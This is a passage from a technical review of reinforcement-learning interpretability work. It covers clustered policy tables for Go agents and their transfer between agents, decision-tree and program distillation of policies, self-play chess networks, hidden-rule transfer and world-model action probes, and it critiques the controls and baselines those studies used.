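The PPO agent's table won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the full network. The DQN agent's table won 64.1%, compared with 54.5% for its network. Pravetz suspects that the DQN network did worse because it was still making occasional random moves during testing.

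Pravetz tested whether clusters determine the move by replacing the cluster in each of 500 positions with five alternatives in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. But the cluster is the table's only input, so this figure only measures how often two rows list different moves. It doesn't show that the original network, which uses all 128 numbers, relies on the same 64 groups.

Pravetz also replaced the table's move with a random legal one whenever a particular cluster came up. For cluster 16, which covers 15.4% of positions, this reduced the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For cluster 47, the most common at 33.0%, the win rate fell only to 90.6%. A cluster's frequency therefore doesn't show how important it is. Cluster 16 may contain positions where a random move would be disastrous for any player, so the test doesn't show that the cluster captures a useful strategy.

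### Moving the table to another agent

Each agent numbers its clusters differently, so the clusters must be matched before the transfer. Pravetz measured the cosine similarity between every cluster centre in one agent and every centre in the other, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

For example, suppose agents A and B each have two clusters. A1's similarity is 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2's is 0.7 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. If each A cluster is matched to its nearest B cluster, both go to B1. The Hungarian algorithm matches each A cluster to a different B cluster, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total similarity of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the other one-to-one pairing.

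The second agent's encoder then identifies the cluster, and the first agent's table chooses the move, with no further training. These are the results against GnuGo, which a random player beats 3.5% of the time:

| Table from | Encoder from | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | DQN agent | 76.4% |
| PPO agent | DQN agent | 69.5% |
| DQN agent | PPO agent | 49.8% |
| Imitation agent | PPO agent | 41.5% |
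| DQN agent | Imitation agent | 38.7% |
| PPO agent | Imitation agent | 0.0% |

Pravetz concludes that transfer needs a strong source and a target whose encoder distinguishes between positions. The imitation agent's encoder failed the second condition because it put every position it met during play into the same cluster. Attaching the PPO agent's table to this encoder produced a player that always passed.

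### Winning without using the board

The imitation agent's own table won 98% of its games, although it always used the same row. So a policy that ignores the board can beat GnuGo almost every time on this small board, and a high win rate is weak evidence that a policy contains any strategy. The PPO agent's 64 clusters improved on the 98% win rate by about one percentage point.

The best transfer result, 76.4%, has a related problem. The imitation agent had trained only one row, so its table can't have supplied 64 strategic concepts to the DQN agent. Pravetz attributes the result to moves learned from an expert. It seems more likely that the untrained rows produced much the same order of preference as the trained one, and that this order happens to work well against GnuGo.

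Pravetz tried other ways to match the PPO agent's clusters to the DQN agent's:

| Matching | Games won |
|---|---|
| Nearest match for each cluster | 97.2% |
| Best one-to-one match | 68.8% |
| One-to-one match after rotating the centres | 51.6% |
| Random one-to-one match | 48.4% on average, from 0% to 96% |
| Same cluster numbers | 9.2% |

The nearest-match method mapped all 64 clusters to a single cluster. The policy then played one action in every position, so Pravetz rightly discounts its result. "One action" presumably means that the agent took the first legal move in a fixed order, because its games averaged 48.9 moves and a player can't keep placing stones on the same point.

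The random matches are a bigger problem for the method, because their results vary so much that the best one-to-one match isn't significantly better than they are (*p* = 0.29). Keeping the same cluster numbers is another arbitrary match, so its 9.2% is a poor baseline. Pravetz repeated the main transfer tests with ten seeds, but the clustering seed was fixed and the matching involves no randomness, so all ten apparently used the same match. The reported spread of 3.2 percentage points is no larger than expected from chance in batches of 100 games, and it doesn't show how well another match would have performed.

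There is also little reason to expect cosine similarity to find the right match, because the agents started from different random weights and need not share coordinates. The reported similarity after matching was only 0.02–0.05 and did not predict which transfers worked.

The clusters change when k-means starts from another seed, as the adjusted Rand index of 0.214 showed earlier. Pravetz replies that normalised mutual information was higher, at 0.587. However, this second measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, which can be substantial with 64 clusters.

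Pravetz also trained the transferred policy further. Its win rate fell from about 69% before this training to 60% after 50,000 steps, and later peaked at 83% in a single run. A policy trained from scratch had reached only 27% after 400,000 steps.

The method failed in Breakout, where the PPO agent scored 15.1 points per life with its full network and 0.3 with clusters, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on the ball's motion, which a cluster doesn't preserve. The agent's own policy uses the full features, so they must contain enough information to play, and the clustering must have discarded it. K-means can group two positions because their features are almost the same, even when they need opposite moves.

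A better test in Go would use an opponent that no fixed order of moves can beat. It would also repeat the clustering many times and compare each matched transfer with random matches of the same clusters.

### Trees and programs with hand-made inputs

Most simple policies in the literature learn from a teacher network's actions and take inputs that people chose, without using the network's activations. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 such policies, including linear models, trees and small neural networks.

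One of their programs drives a car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and has to rock back and forth. From the car's position *x* and velocity *v*, it computes three scores:

left = 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575

coast = −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.63

right = −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

The program chooses the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at *x* = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. The policy has nine numbers, and a reader can see that it pushes in the direction of travel.

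Kohler and colleagues found that students trained with DAgger did better than those trained with behaviour cloning on the control tasks and simulated robots. In behaviour cloning, a student trains only on states that the teacher visited, so one mistake may take it to a state it hasn't learned to handle. DAgger lets the student play, labels each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, and adds these examples to the training data. Students almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. Even the Atari inputs were lists of objects rather than pixels.

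Trees grow quickly as tasks get harder. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) allowed trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Within this limit, trees matched the teacher's return of 355 on a swimming robot, but kept only 56% of the teacher's return on a running robot and 46% on a walking one.

They then removed branches that the policy rarely used, checking the return after each step. On a version of LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the full tree of 1,024 leaves had a return of 236.5. The return fell to 137.9 at 116 leaves, then rose to 206.4 at 32 leaves, about 78% of the teacher's return. Returns varied by around 100 points or more between episodes, so part of this recovery may be luck. Still, most of the leaves were apparently unnecessary.

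Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show how much the choice of inputs can matter when decision trees are trained to imitate networks. Their networks steer teams of drones and send messages between them. Trees given 50 hand-made features matched 97.9% of the networks' actions, while trees given the 14 raw observations matched 78.2%. The raw observations cover only position, velocity and local sensing, whereas 20 of the hand-made features describe communication. Because the networks also use messages, part of the gap comes from extra information and not from a better description of the same information.

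These trees have a depth of 15 and about 1,800 internal nodes. A person could follow one decision in at most 15 comparisons but would struggle to understand the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues measure these separately, using the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for how hard one decision is to follow, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for how hard the whole policy is to understand.

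### Trees with network features

Few hand-made descriptions exist for a screen full of pixels, so Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, took their inputs from the network. In two Atari games, an image network reduces the last four frames to 16 numbers. A tree, a logistic regression or a linear regression then learns to predict the agent's action from them. In LunarLander, the inputs are eight physical quantities instead, such as height and vertical speed. These are the returns as a percentage of the teacher's:

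| Game and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression does badly because it treats the action's number as a quantity. If the agent chooses action 2 half the time and action 8 otherwise, the regression's best prediction is the average, 5, which may be an unrelated movement.

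The last row also shows that higher fidelity doesn't guarantee a higher return. The tree agreed with the DQN agent on 78.0% of states and logistic regression on 73.0%, yet logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return and beat the agent it was copying.

The Atari trees suggest that 16 network features can be enough for a simple policy. But these features are the whole output of a layer rather than components recovered by a decomposition method. They also have no known meaning, so a rule such as "if feature 13 is above 0.81 and feature 7 is at most 1.97" is explicit but explains nothing about the game. Qian and colleagues list this as a limitation. The published diagrams show trees cut to a depth of three, whereas the returns come from the full trees.

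The teachers trained with A2C, a third algorithm, chose the same action in every recorded state of both Atari games, so a tree with one leaf matched them perfectly. Comparing each tree with a policy that always chooses the teacher's most common action would show how much the tree had learned.

This and the results on random image layers make the missing controls important. We don't know whether trees built from 16 principal components of the screen, or from 16 outputs of an untrained network, would have been equally good.

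### Small networks that learn only from outputs

A small network can take the board as its input and learn from a stronger player's moves, without access to that player's activations. In AlphaZero-style training, the network does this continually by learning to predict the output of its own search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained such a network, with 6.32 million weights, in two and a half days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

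For each position, the network learns to predict how often the search visited each move and who won the game. These targets show which moves the search preferred, but not the replies that made it reject the others.

The network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000. By the usual Elo formula, the version without search would score about 1% against the version with 100 searches. The network's training targets came from searches of 300 to 800 visits, so it learned only part of what those searches had found. It is unclear whether it had too little capacity, too little training or the wrong kind of training data.

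*Chessformer* instead trains students on games from a fixed teacher, a Leela network with 100 million weights that searched 600 positions per move. One of the students has 4 million weights. Component-based teaching has to produce better students than this baseline.

Braun's network also offers a simple way to run that test. During training, it has two extra outputs, which predict the next position's search result and how long the game will last. Braun removes them before the network plays, but whatever they taught the shared layers remains. A researcher could add a similar output that predicts the teacher's recovered components:

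loss = error on moves and result + λ × error on components

The student would still run without its teacher. If it learned faster than both a student trained with λ = 0 and one trained to predict random directions from the teacher's activations, it would have learned something from the components beyond the moves. This would be a stricter test than the experiments that taught earlier AlphaZero checkpoints, because those used the components only to choose positions.

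### Transfer between hidden rules

Mathew and colleagues measured transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules by training an agent on one rule and then continuing its training on another. Their measure is

*T* = training needed after the first rule / training needed from scratch

so a value below 1 means the first rule helped. They compared two ways of presenting the board. One uses eight maps, each showing where a particular shape or colour appears. The other lists the objects and gives each one's shape, colour and position together.

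Agents with the object list reused parts of rules to learn new rules faster. One target rule combines a reading order with a preference for nearby buckets. Agents with the object list learned it about five times as fast (*T* ≈ 0.2) after practising both parts separately, while agents with maps gained little. A second target combines a colour rule with a clockwise order of buckets. Agents with the object list needed half as much training on it after practising both parts.

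The object list also led to more harmful transfer. Practising only the clockwise order made the second target slower to learn (*T* above 1.7), and some unrelated rules raised *T* above 3. With maps, *T* was usually 1.2 to 1.8 for unrelated rules. The researchers conclude that the object list produces stronger abstractions, which help or hinder depending on the next task.

This fits most of the results, but not all. Agents that had maps and had practised only the colour rule reached *T* ≈ 0.13 on the second target, the largest gain described here. In several cases, agents that had maps and had already learned the clockwise rule took longer to learn it again than agents starting from scratch took to learn it. The measure therefore depends on how easily a trained network can be retrained, as well as on what it knows.

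These experiments transfer the whole network, so they can't show which component helped. A more specific test would be to find a "red goes to bucket 0" feature in the trained agent, remove it, and check whether the agent loses its advantage on the combined rule but keeps its other skills.

### Information that doesn't transfer

A component can be easy to read in one setting and useless in another, even within a single network. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, studied this in world models, which predict the next latent state from the current one and an action, much like MuZero's dynamics function. They trained probes to work backwards from a change in the latent state to the action that caused it. One probe learned from real changes, which come from encoding the next observation, and another from changes that the model predicted. They then tested each probe on both kinds:

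*D*(*i*, *j*) = mean squared error of the probe trained on kind *i* and tested on kind *j*

Suppose a real action of size *a* changes the first latent number by *a* and leaves the second alone. The model predicts the first change roughly, but it also predicts that the second number changes by 10*a*, which it can do because it receives the action as an input. A probe trained on predicted changes can then recover the action perfectly by dividing the change in the second number by ten. On real changes, the same probe always outputs zero. The action can still be recovered from real changes, but the probe would have to use the first number instead.

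To see whether this matters for planning, Chen and colleagues trained some models to make actions easier to read from real changes, from predicted ones, or from both. On a task in which a robot moves a cube, the results were as follows, with errors multiplied by 100:

| Extra training | Error on real changes | Error on predicted changes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.65 | 37 | 74% |
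| Real changes | 15.87 | 15 | 84% |
| Predicted changes | 33.77 | 11 | 78% |
| Both | 15.40 | 9 | 84% |

Making actions easier to read from predicted changes affected planning success much less than making them easier to read from real changes. Across a larger set of models for this task, the error in reading actions from real changes had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for ordinary prediction error. Adding a measure of how badly the probe transferred from real to predicted changes raised the first correlation only to 0.82. In a simpler navigation task, training on predicted changes produced the best planner (94% success), even though it barely improved the reading of actions from real changes. The evidence that actions should be readable from real changes is therefore fairly strong, but poor transfer between real and predicted changes isn't always harmful.

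A simple policy trained on a planner's imagined states may learn a code that appears only in those states. It could then copy the planner almost perfectly on held-out imagined states but fail on real observations. Testing the policy on latent states from real play, without retraining, would reveal this before anyone relied on the components.
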